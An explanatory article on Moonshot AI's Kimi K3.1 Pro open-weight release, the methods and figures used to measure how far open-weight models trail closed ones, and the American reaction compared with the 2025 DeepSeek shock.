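# American Reaction to Kimi K3.1 Pro and the Narrowing Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models

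## Kimi K3.1 Pro and the difference between open and closed models

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a large language model from Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing. Moonshot released it through its apps and paid developer service on 23 October 2026, and on 4 November it published the model's files for anyone to download. The model drew attention in the United States because it came close to the best American models, which are closed, meaning that their developers keep them on their own or their partners' computers. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, gives it a composite score of 55 in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) and places it among the leading models. The debate that followed was about how far downloadable models still trail closed ones, and whether American limits on access to the strongest models could have kept the downloadable ones further behind.

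### What it means to publish the weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in a sequence of tokens and calculates how likely each possible next token is. Most of that calculation is multiplying numbers that represent the text by numbers stored in the model, called parameters or weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps to improve the predictions. Nearly everything the model learns is stored in the weights, so for most purposes, anyone who has a copy of them has the model.

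An open-weight model has weights that other people can download and run under a licence. A closed model stays on the computers of its developer or a partner, and customers send it text and get text back. The American models with which Moonshot mainly compared K3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, are both closed. Strictly, the developer of an "open source" model also publishes its training data and training code. An open-weight release need not include either, though news reports often call models like Moonshot's "open source".

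The practical difference is that users of an open model do not depend on its developer. *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report published before the weights were released, said the weights would let developers run and change the system without Moonshot's involvement. The files are on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives a short command for running the model as a server that accepts requests in the format OpenAI's service uses, so a company can switch existing software to its own copy with few changes. The company can also train its copy further, for example on its own documents. Neither use requires sending text outside the company.

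Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. Every request to a closed model passes through machines that the developer or its partner controls, so the developer can withdraw the model, alter it or cut off a customer. Moonshot has no such control over downloaded copies of K3.1 Pro, which would keep working even if it removed the model from Hugging Face. Some researchers choose open weights for this reason. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a paper on using language models to imitate survey respondents, notes that open weights "can be pinned and rerun indefinitely", whereas a model behind a commercial service can drift.

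The drawback of that permanence is that a developer cannot fix a mistake in copies it no longer controls. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. The licence still binds users, but only as far as a court will enforce it. The developer therefore has to remove anything it doesn't want in the model before release. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot had cut hacking data before releasing these weights.

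For twelve days, Moonshot had promised to release K3.1 Pro's weights but had not yet done so. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, wrote on 26 October that until the files appeared the term open-weight "describes an intention", and that nobody outside the company could check its numbers. The second claim is slightly overstated, because outsiders could already test the model through Moonshot's service. Artificial Analysis did so and listed it as a proprietary model. But outsiders could not run the model themselves, or be sure that the model they tested in October was the one Moonshot would publish in November.

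### Moonshot AI and the two releases

Zhilin Yang founded Moonshot, and its backers include the Chinese technology group Alibaba and the investment firm HongShan, formerly Sequoia China. In April 2026, Moonshot was valued at $18 billion and its annual recurring revenue (current subscription and usage income, scaled up to a year) had passed $100 million, according to CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026). *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), cites Bloomberg's figures of $300 million in June and more than $1 billion by August, with $2 billion expected by the end of the year. More of this revenue comes from abroad than from China. Moonshot gives away its models' weights and earns its revenue by running the models for people who would rather not run them themselves. It is preparing to go public.

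The direct ancestor of K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026. Until then the largest Chinese models had 1.6 trillion parameters, as Country News' *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026) reported. K3 has 2.8 trillion. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch post, promised the weights by 27 July and conceded that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The weights came out on the promised day. Many of the best-known American reactions date from those weeks in July and concern K3. K3.1 Pro followed 99 days after K3, again with the service first and the weights later. (Chinese reports date the launch 24 October and the weights 5 November, because of the time difference.)

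K3.1 Pro has the same parameter counts and context window as K3. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) lists 2.8 trillion total parameters, about 104 billion of them active at a time, and a context window of around one million tokens. Moonshot rounds the total up when it calls the model "3T-class", and some reports give the figure as three trillion.

The total and active counts differ because of a design called mixture of experts. Most of the weights sit in many separate sub-networks, called "experts", and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, the router in K3 selects 16 of 896 experts, so each token uses less than 4 per cent of the model's weights.

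This means the model needs much less computation than its size suggests, but no less storage, because the next token may need different experts. At 16 bits per parameter, 2.8 trillion parameters fill 5.6 terabytes, and at 4 bits they still fill 1.4. Both figures appear in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT Home, which adds that a single machine with consumer graphics cards has basically no chance of running the model. For K3, Moonshot recommended a cluster of at least 64 accelerators, which are specialised chips for AI computing. Anyone can download the model, but those who can run it are mostly companies, universities and governments with enough hardware, or customers of a firm that has it.

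The context window is the amount of text the model can process at once. Artificial Analysis equates a million tokens with roughly 1,500 A4 pages. Windows of this size matter most for long agent tasks, in which a model uses tools such as a command line or a web browser over many steps and has to keep track of what it has already done.

### More training on the same base

Developers build a model like this in two stages. In pre-training, the first and largest run, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2 was pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). The result is a base model, which contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. Post-training covers all the training after that, which for a model like this is mostly reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program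 or another model scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, describes K3.1 Pro as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3, with substantially larger post-training compute". Moonshot did not pre-train a new model. The company says it used a single reinforcement learning run to train the model across hundreds of fields of work, and that the model improved in every one. The emphasis was on coding, 3D modelling, financial research and long agent tasks.

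Much of the post describes the infrastructure this training required. An attempt at a long task can involve hours of running code, and each attempt needs a sandbox, an isolated computer where the model can break things harmlessly. Thousands of attempts of very different lengths have to share the same chips without leaving them idle. The tasks also need checking, because a faulty scoring program will reward the wrong behaviour and the model will learn it. Moonshot says it reworked its sandboxes, scheduling and quality checks until each extra unit of computing brought "stable, predictable returns". In an internal demonstration of the kind of work Moonshot wanted the model to do, K3.1 Pro built a simulator of human walking and kept revising the controller through 167 missions and 420 reviews. The simulated figure collapsed within seconds at the start and walked for 11.2 seconds by the end.

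This is the company's own account, and outsiders can confirm only part of it from the published weights. They can see the model's size and structure and repeat the tests, but the weights contain no record of how much computing went into the training or what the tasks were. The description of K3.1 Pro as K3 plus training also leaves out a limited design change. According to IT Home, Moonshot replaced some of K3's full-attention layers, which compare each token with all the earlier ones, with sparse layers, which make fewer comparisons and so need less computing on long texts. The base model is still K3's.

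Moonshot produced a markedly better model in a little over three months without repeating pre-training, which is a huge undertaking for a model of nearly three trillion parameters. The need for pre-training may therefore not slow Moonshot down as much as a rival might hope. Post-training also starts from the weights, so other groups that downloaded K3 in July could in principle have tried the same thing, if they had the chips and the skill and the licence allowed it. Huxiu reports that Moonshot still plans an even larger flagship next, along with a cheaper "Flash" model.

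Distillation, another method that comes up constantly in the American debate, means training one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. The teacher can be the developer's own model, as seems to be the case with K3. *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party notes on K3's technical report published on Hugging Face, describes nine specialist versions, each trained for one combination of subject area and reasoning effort, that together served as teachers for the final model. The teacher can also be a competitor's closed model. The developer can't access that model's weights, but can get its answers as any customer can, and train on them after collecting enough.

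A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date. In July, Moonshot compared K3 with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but by October the main comparison was with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. An open-weight model that matches July's frontier models in October is still behind the leading models.

### Timeline

- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and sets off the shock in American markets and opinion that people now call the "DeepSeek moment". *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which compares that release with K3's, finds that both models came close to the frontier on popular benchmarks, but that K3, unlike R1, did not sell at a discount.
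- July 2025: Moonshot releases Kimi K2, with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active.
- 6 November 2025: Moonshot releases K2 Thinking, a version for long reasoning. TestingCatalog's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) reports that it can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row.
- 27 January 2026: Kimi K2.5 adds images and video, as Mehta (2026), in *China’s Moonshot releases a new open-source model Kimi K2.5*, reported.
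- April 2026: Moonshot releases Kimi K2.6, aimed at coding and long tasks.
- 16 July 2026: Moonshot launches Kimi K3 in its apps and developer service.
- 27 July 2026: Moonshot publishes K3's weights, a download of 1.56 terabytes by the count of Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.
- 17 and 19 October 2026: DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, release V4.1 Flash-1017 and M3.1 Flash, both built for speed and low cost.
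- 23 October 2026: Moonshot launches Kimi K3.1 Pro in its apps and developer service.
- 4 November 2026: Moonshot publishes the weights of K3.1 Pro. TechNode reports the next day that Huawei has announced support for running the model on its Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems.

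## How the gap between open and closed models is measured

In the six weeks after Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, published estimates of the gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed ones included 3 points, 12 points, 64 days, 93 days and up to nine months. Most of these figures can be true at once because they measure different things. A composite index averages many tests into one score, while a single test covers one kind of work. A time lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it.

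### Points on a composite index

Most reports on K3.1 Pro used Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a weighted average of separate tests. The current version, 5.0.1, has nine tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. They fall into four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. If a model solves 67 per cent of the tasks on a test with 10 per cent of the weight, that test adds 6.7 points to its score.

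Some tests don't produce a percentage. In AA-Briefcase, models work through business projects that run over several simulated weeks, and each model gets an Elo rating, as used in chess. The rating combines checks against a list of requirements with head-to-head comparisons of the models' work. Artificial Analysis converts it to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. The top rating of 1,812 becomes 66 per cent, which is worth 9.8 points because the test has a weight of 15 per cent.

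When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, the index was at version 4.3.2, which had ten tests. K3.1 Pro scored 55, up from 44 for K3. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, and Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 53 each.

Reports disagreed about where this put K3.1 Pro in the ranking. Willison wrote that it was "behind only" Opus 5.5, which reads like second place but is true only among the five models he compared. Schock (2026), in *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*, correctly had it fourth. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists it as number 4 of 215 models. Those models are all in the same price class, so a much cheaper one could have ranked higher, but Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, also gives fourth place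 overall. The three models ahead came from Anthropic and Meta, according to Le Fil IA's *Le modèle chinois Kimi K3.1 Pro rattrape peu à peu Claude Opus* (2026). Besides Opus 5.5, they were probably Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Meta's Muse Wonder Full, which each have the top score on one of the tests in the current version.

The ranking changed four days later, on 27 October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index. Opus 5.5 scored 58, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and K3.1 Pro scored 46. The gap between K3.1 Pro and the leader grew from 3 points to 12, though neither model had changed. GPT-6 Astra, which had been 2 points behind K3.1 Pro, was now 11 points ahead. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50, so K3.1 Pro was seventh at best.

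The 12-point gap understated how far open models trailed that day, because Moonshot had not yet published the weights. The best models available to download were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both scored 32, which is 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

It is possible to work out where the 12 points came from. On four of the nine tests, K3.1 Pro was far behind Opus 5.5:

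- HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the expert question set Humanity's Last Exam: 37 per cent against 68
- Terminal-Bench-Science, which has research tasks that an agent carries out through a command line: 34 against 59
- CritPt v2, which has research-level physics problems: 45 against 61
- FrontierCode 2.0, which has changes to real software projects: 25.5 against 46

*Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) gives the FrontierCode score for K3.1 Pro, and the other figures are in the announcement of version 5. Multiplying each difference by the weight of its test gives 3.1, 3.8, 1.6 and 3.1 points, or about 11.5 in total. These four tests make up half the weight of the index and account for almost the whole gap, so the two models are roughly level on the other half.

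Public test questions in K3.1 Pro's training data can explain at most part of the 11.5 points. Artificial Analysis emphasises that 60 per cent of version 5 relies on private test sets or hidden answers, which would remove that advantage, but HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which together make up about 7 of the points, both belong to the other 40 per cent. A simpler explanation is that version 5 gives 15 per cent of its weight to a new science test on which K3.1 Pro does badly, and drops GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks on which K3.1 Pro had come third.

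The measured gap also depends on which version of Humanity's Last Exam is used. On the old version, K3.1 Pro scored 52 and Opus 5.5 scored 61, a gap of 9 percentage points. On HLE-Diamond, the refined version, Opus 5.5 scored higher than before and K3.1 Pro scored lower, which widened the gap to 31 points.

Scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index are not comparable. Kimi K2.6 scored 54 in April (Artificial Analysis, *Recent open weights model launches*, 2026) and K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October, but the one-point difference is not a reliable measure of Moonshot's progress because Artificial Analysis kept making the index harder. Version 4.1, announced in June, moved it towards agent tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions on which the best models had no room left to improve. Version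 4.3 then added a newer edition of Terminal-Bench and a test of business workflows, as Artificial Analysis announced on X.

The table gives the gap at several points in 2026. The June figures come from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which calculates them using Artificial Analysis's data.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Open-weight model | Closed model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
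| 30 April | 4 | Kimi K2.6, 54 | GPT-5.5, 60 | 6 |
| 17 June | 4.1 | GLM-5.2, 51 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 9 |
| 23 October | 4.3.2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 (weights promised) | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 3 |
| 27 October | 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 (weights promised) | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 12 |
| 27 October | 5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 and GLM-5.3, 32 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 26 |

Each row is a fair comparison, but comparing values down the last column is risky because a point is not worth the same on every version. Comparisons over time are safest within one version. According to 佘宗明 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the gap on version 4.3 was 12 points just before K3.1 Pro launched, and Artificial Analysis said that releasing the weights would cut it to 3, a reduction of three quarters.

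Some limits also apply to every version of the index. It consists mainly of English text, so it wouldn't show an advantage in Chinese. In AA-Briefcase, language models judge the work. Artificial Analysis uses panels of three to limit how much any model family can favour itself, but the judges all come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If judges prefer work in the style of their own family, the closed American models benefit and K3.1 Pro doesn't. It is hard to say how large that effect is, if it exists.

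Many models have effort settings that control how much computing they spend on a question, and headline scores usually come from the highest setting. On version 5, Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, where it costs a tenth as much to run. K3.1 Pro's 46 is between the two. Whether an open-weight model trails the frontier therefore depends partly on which setting of the closed model a customer would pay for.

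### Scores on single tests

The score from a single test is easier to interpret than a weighted average of several. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has 66 tasks in which an agent must use a command line to do something, such as repair a program. Automatic checks determine whether it succeeded. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times and reports the share of attempts that pass.

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, gave K3.1 Pro 67 per cent, the highest score of any model it tested. K3 got 13 per cent. Moonshot AI's launch post put K3.1 Pro second with 65.7 per cent, behind Opus 5.5 at 66.4 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2. The disagreement over first place matters little, because the benchmark has 66 tasks, each worth about 1.5 percentage points, and K3.1 Pro trails Opus by less than half a task in Moonshot's figures.

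The next table shows the strong and weak results in per cent. As Franzen points out, Moonshot's figures mix results from its own tests with scores published elsewhere, and the agent software and test conditions differed. Artificial Analysis tests all models the same way.

| Test | Source of the scores | K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Moonshot | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 |
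| SWE-Marathon (long coding tasks) | Moonshot | 51.7 | 46.3 | 42.5 |
| OfficeQA Pro v2 (financial documents) | Moonshot | 64.4 | 62.2 | 54.4 |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | Artificial Analysis | 73 | 70 | – |
| GDP.pdf (long professional documents) | Artificial Analysis | 31 | 26 | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Artificial Analysis | 25.5 | 46 | 42 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Moonshot | 38.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 |
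| Terminal-Bench-Science | Artificial Analysis | 34 | 59 | 63 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Artificial Analysis | 52 | 61 | – |
| HLE-Diamond | Artificial Analysis | 37 | 68 | 64 |
| CritPt | Artificial Analysis | 25 | 32 | – |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Artificial Analysis | 45 | 61 | 72 |

Moonshot's and Artificial Analysis's results agree quite well on the benchmarks they both report. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Moonshot's scores for all three models are 4 or 5 points higher than Artificial Analysis's, but K3.1 Pro trails Opus by 25 points in both sets of results. Moonshot published this result in its launch material, although it is by far the worst comparison there for K3.1 Pro.

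A developer can still make its model look better by choosing which tests to publish. In July, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot had published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). However, K3 ranked below GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index.

The weak results fit the emphasis on coding and agent tasks in Moonshot's post-training. The score rose by 54 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but only from 47 to 52 on Humanity's Last Exam, from 23 to 25 on CritPt, and from 59 to 61 on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. Small gains on knowledge questions are roughly what one would expect without new pre-training.

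Coding also involves several different skills. On Kimi Code Bench 3.0 Long-horizon, an internal Moonshot test, K3.1 Pro improved on K3 by only about 5 points, from 55.95 to 61.2 per cent. On FrontierCode 2.0, it scored below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, which scored 14 points less on the whole index. FrontierCode measures whether a software project's maintainer would accept a change. Code can run correctly and still fail, for example because it alters more than it should or doesn't match the project's style. Perhaps K3.1 Pro is better at getting code to work than at writing code that maintainers would accept, though the tasks in the two tests differ in other ways too.

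A model may also have seen the test before, because public benchmarks are on the internet and can end up in training data even when nobody intends it. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* compares estimates of the gap from public and private tests. Both show the same trend, but the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

That factor may be too high. The same post notes that people who run private tests on Chinese models often use other hosting companies so that the developer doesn't see their questions. A careless host can make a model perform worse than it should, which makes the gap look larger than it is. This can't have affected the first results for K3.1 Pro, because only Moonshot had the weights until 4 November.

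A test also covers only the work that its makers chose. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government and real estate. They argue that many ordinary tasks already don't justify paying for the strongest models, so a test of the frontier should cover the fields where those models matter most. A company that wants a model for routine office work could reasonably prefer a test of ordinary tasks, which would probably show a smaller gap.

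### Time lag

A company or government that wants to know how long an advantage lasts needs a time lag, because points and percentages don't measure duration. For an open-weight model released on date D with score S, the lag is D − T, where T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored S or more.

Measuring the gap over several years requires a scale that stays the same, which the Intelligence Index does not provide. In June, yaroslavvb scored every model since 2023 on version 4.1 of the index to get around this, but the old models all bunch together near the bottom. Artificial Analysis has since made a scale for this purpose, the Progress Index, which it launched on the same day as version 5 of the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an "item response theory estimate of general capability".

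Item response theory comes from educational testing, where different pupils sit different exams and someone has to compare them. In a common form of the theory, each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a number a that says how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The probability that the model answers correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. A computer then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. As long as each generation of models took some of the same tests as the next, every model gets a place on one scale, even if the oldest and newest have no test in common. The method assumes that one number can describe how capable a model is, which is a rough approximation for a model as uneven as K3.1 Pro.

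The 93 days that several reports mention come from a calculation on this index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives K3.1 Pro a score of 337. The first closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and Raschka's day counts put its release on 1 September. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, a lag of 64 days. The 93 days run from Fable 5.1's release to 3 December, when Raschka wrote his post and nobody had yet released a better open-weight model than K3.1 Pro. If the lag is instead measured to the launch of Moonshot's service on 23 October, it is 52 days.

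EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) overstates how long Moonshot took to catch up. Its headline has K3.1 Pro reaching the American level "within 93 days", but that count includes the 29 days between the release of the weights and Raschka's post, so Moonshot took at most 64 days.

The 64 days are how long the capability of Fable 5.1 was available only in closed models, as this index measures it. The 93 days are the age of the best capability that anyone could download on 3 December, a number that increases by one every day until a better open-weight model appears.

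For this reason, the lag follows a sawtooth pattern over time. When K3's weights came out on 27 July, it was 95 days behind, counting from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April. By 4 November, 100 days later, K3 was 195 days behind, and K3.1 Pro cut the lag to 64 days that day. (Other open-weight models may have improved slightly on K3 in between.) Measurements taken on release days capture only the low points, so they are smaller than an average over all days.

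Raschka also gives the lag at release for some other models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and DeepSeek's R1 was 130. Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December and is the best American open-weight model on this index, was 175 days behind. These numbers don't support the idea that open-weight models have been steadily catching up. K3.1 Pro had the smallest lag of the group, but Llama 3.1 405B was only a week further behind in 2024. The lag also depends heavily on the country, since the best Chinese and American open-weight models are about three months apart.

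A time lag is less exact than it sounds because closed models improve in jumps, with each release. A one-point difference in an open-weight model's score can change which closed model it is compared with, and so change the lag by weeks. The choice of index can have the same effect. On version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index, K3.1 Pro was 2 points ahead of Fable 5.1, so the calculation would have had to use a later closed model, and the lag would have been shorter than 64 days.

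### What changed in November

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, five days after the weights of K3.1 Pro came out. It scores 368 on the Progress Index, so the best closed model now leads the best open-weight one by 31 points.

The time lag did not change, because it depends on when closed models reached the level of K3.1 Pro, which is still 1 September however good the next model is. Yaroslavvb had warned about this in June, pointing out that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, the closed model it matched, but that Claude Fable 5 was already well ahead of both. The time lag can be short even when the capability gap is large, if closed developers have just made a big advance.

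A gap of 31 points represents roughly ten weeks or half a year of progress, depending on the period used to calculate the rate. Ergo's score of 323 corresponds roughly to Claude Fable 5, from 9 June, and K3.1 Pro's 337 to Fable 5.1, from 1 September. Closed models therefore took 84 days to gain about 14 points, and at that pace 31 points would take half a year. But Anthropic went from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 in 69 days, and at that pace 31 points would take ten weeks. Both estimates are rough because the two older Claude models may have scored somewhat higher than the open-weight models used here as stand-ins for them. Still, the estimates differ so much that anyone converting points into months should say which period the rate comes from.

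OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also came out before the end of the month. Kan and colleagues ranked it first on GDPx on 26 November, but found it weak at software engineering. They called Fable 5.2 "smart but expensive". Astra's first place doesn't mean it is better at everything, and K3.1 Pro has some of its best results in coding.

Early December reports of a gap of "11 to 12 points" probably don't account for either of these models. EconoTimes used that figure on 4 December, with a score of 46 to 47 for K3.1 Pro. That gap exactly matches the October results on version 5, where Opus 5.5 scored 58, GPT-6 Astra 57 and K3.1 Pro 46. The article also says K3.1 Pro "at times ranked fourth", which was true only on the previous version. If Fable 5.2 leads on the Intelligence Index as it does on the Progress Index, the current gap is more than 12 points.

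### Why other estimates are longer

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using this index, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. The October 2025 estimate was three months, so the gap had widened slightly by this measure. The gap was 8 points on the index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of about 7 the year before.

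Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, was released on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 in the results Epoch AI published with the May estimate. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind on release, somewhat more than the average.

Epoch also gives wide uncertainty ranges. K2.6's range runs from 148.4 to 159.3. The low end is below the score of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and the high end is above that of GPT-5.5, which came out three days after K2.6. Taken literally, this range means K2.6 could have been more than eight months behind or not behind at all. That probably overstates the uncertainty, since the ranges for most models extend upwards by a similar amount, which suggests that much of the error is shared and cancels out in a comparison. But an estimate of "four months" for any one model could easily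 be off by a month or two.

The four-month estimate is also old. It comes from a study published in May, before K3 or K3.1 Pro existed, and *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's overview of its work on the subject, has nothing more recent on general capability. Epoch AI's later estimates cover narrower skills and show longer gaps. Open-weight models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly in September and six to seven months behind at hacking in October. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government estimate of four to seven months for hacking.

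A September report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also estimated the gap at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. The estimate compares Chinese open-weight models with American frontier models, so it leaves out American open-weight models such as Ergo, which would do worse. On 27 November, Tom's Hardware put the gap at up to nine months.

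Differences in method can account for most of the spread between estimates of two, four and nine months. Raschka's 64 days is the lag of one very good model on the day its weights came out. Epoch's four months is an average over a period, so it includes the weeks when the best open-weight model was getting old. If the factor of two from the LessWrong comparison is right, using private tests could raise four months to nearly eight, and testing a skill on which open-weight models are weak could add more. A user who wants a coding agent would find K3.1 Pro level with the closed models of September and October. It is much further behind on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, so 64 days understates the lag for that kind of work.

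All of these estimates compare publicly available models, and the developers have stronger ones. Raschka notes that the closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. There is some direct evidence of this at Anthropic. In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed the company's research, including progress on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to a summary by Globaia, METR's estimate of that progress was higher than the one Anthropic had published, mainly because it included newer models that were still unreleased. The gap between K3.1 Pro and the best model inside an American lab is therefore probably larger than the gap between K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.2. However, Moonshot also has unreleased work, and outsiders cannot compare what the two countries' labs are running internally.

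## The reaction in Silicon Valley and the comparison with DeepSeek

Kimi K3 alarmed American investors and commentators within a day of its launch in July 2026. K3.1 Pro is a much better model, but most of the people who commented on it by name in October test AI models or write about them. People usually compare the reaction with that of January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 sent American technology shares down sharply.

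### The DeepSeek shock of January 2025

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. On popular benchmarks, R1 came close to the best model OpenAI then sold. Few people outside the field knew the company, which had grown out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund, according to Gul (2026) in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*.

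Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 17 per cent of its value a week later, on 27 January. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index with many technology companies, fell 3.1 per cent the same day. Gul puts the total loss in American technology shares at $1 trillion.

Investors were reacting mainly to a figure in DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the base model of R1. The company estimated that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, assuming it rented the chips. That excluded earlier research and experiments and the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1, but many people took it for the cost of a frontier model. If such a model cost so little, American companies seemed to be buying far more chips than they needed.

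That conclusion turned out to be wrong. According to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, demand for computing rose as reasoning models spread, partly because of DeepSeek's own models. Ji and Pedone report in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that in July 2026, Morgan Stanley thought the largest technology companies could spend over $1 trillion in 2027.

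People have since used the phrase "DeepSeek moment" loosely, to mean either that a Chinese open-weight model has come surprisingly close to the American ones or that the market has panicked. After Moonshot's K2 Thinking became the highest-scoring open-weight model at Artificial Analysis in November 2025, *Kimi Kimi on the Wall* (Xu, 2025) used share prices as the test and pointed out that this time Nvidia had not fallen 17 per cent in a day.

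### The first reactions to K3

K3 came out on 16 July 2026. About a week earlier, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips, had written that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". K3 then went to the top of a leaderboard run by Arena, a company whose users compare the work of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. 林 (2026) reported in *新模型爆火，月之暗面首次回应模型蒸馏、暂停新客订阅等质疑* that K3 scored 1,679 points for front-end code, the part of a website or app that users see, and was the first open-weight model to beat every closed one there.

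Several competitors praised K3. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, called it impressive and named it as the model to beat when he announced an upcoming version of Grok. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, called it "insanely good". According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the most quoted line came from Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models: "frontier open-weight models are now real." In an Associated Press story that Fortune (2026) carried on 18 July, Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said K3 might be "the single biggest release of the year", a claim for which Arena's own leaderboard was the main evidence.

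Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* went furthest, declaring on 17 July that America's commanding lead in advanced AI "is gone". American executives and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. In April, the US government's testing centre had estimated that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind. K3 now ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on Arena's general text leaderboard. On 20 July, Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that some analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap to weeks.

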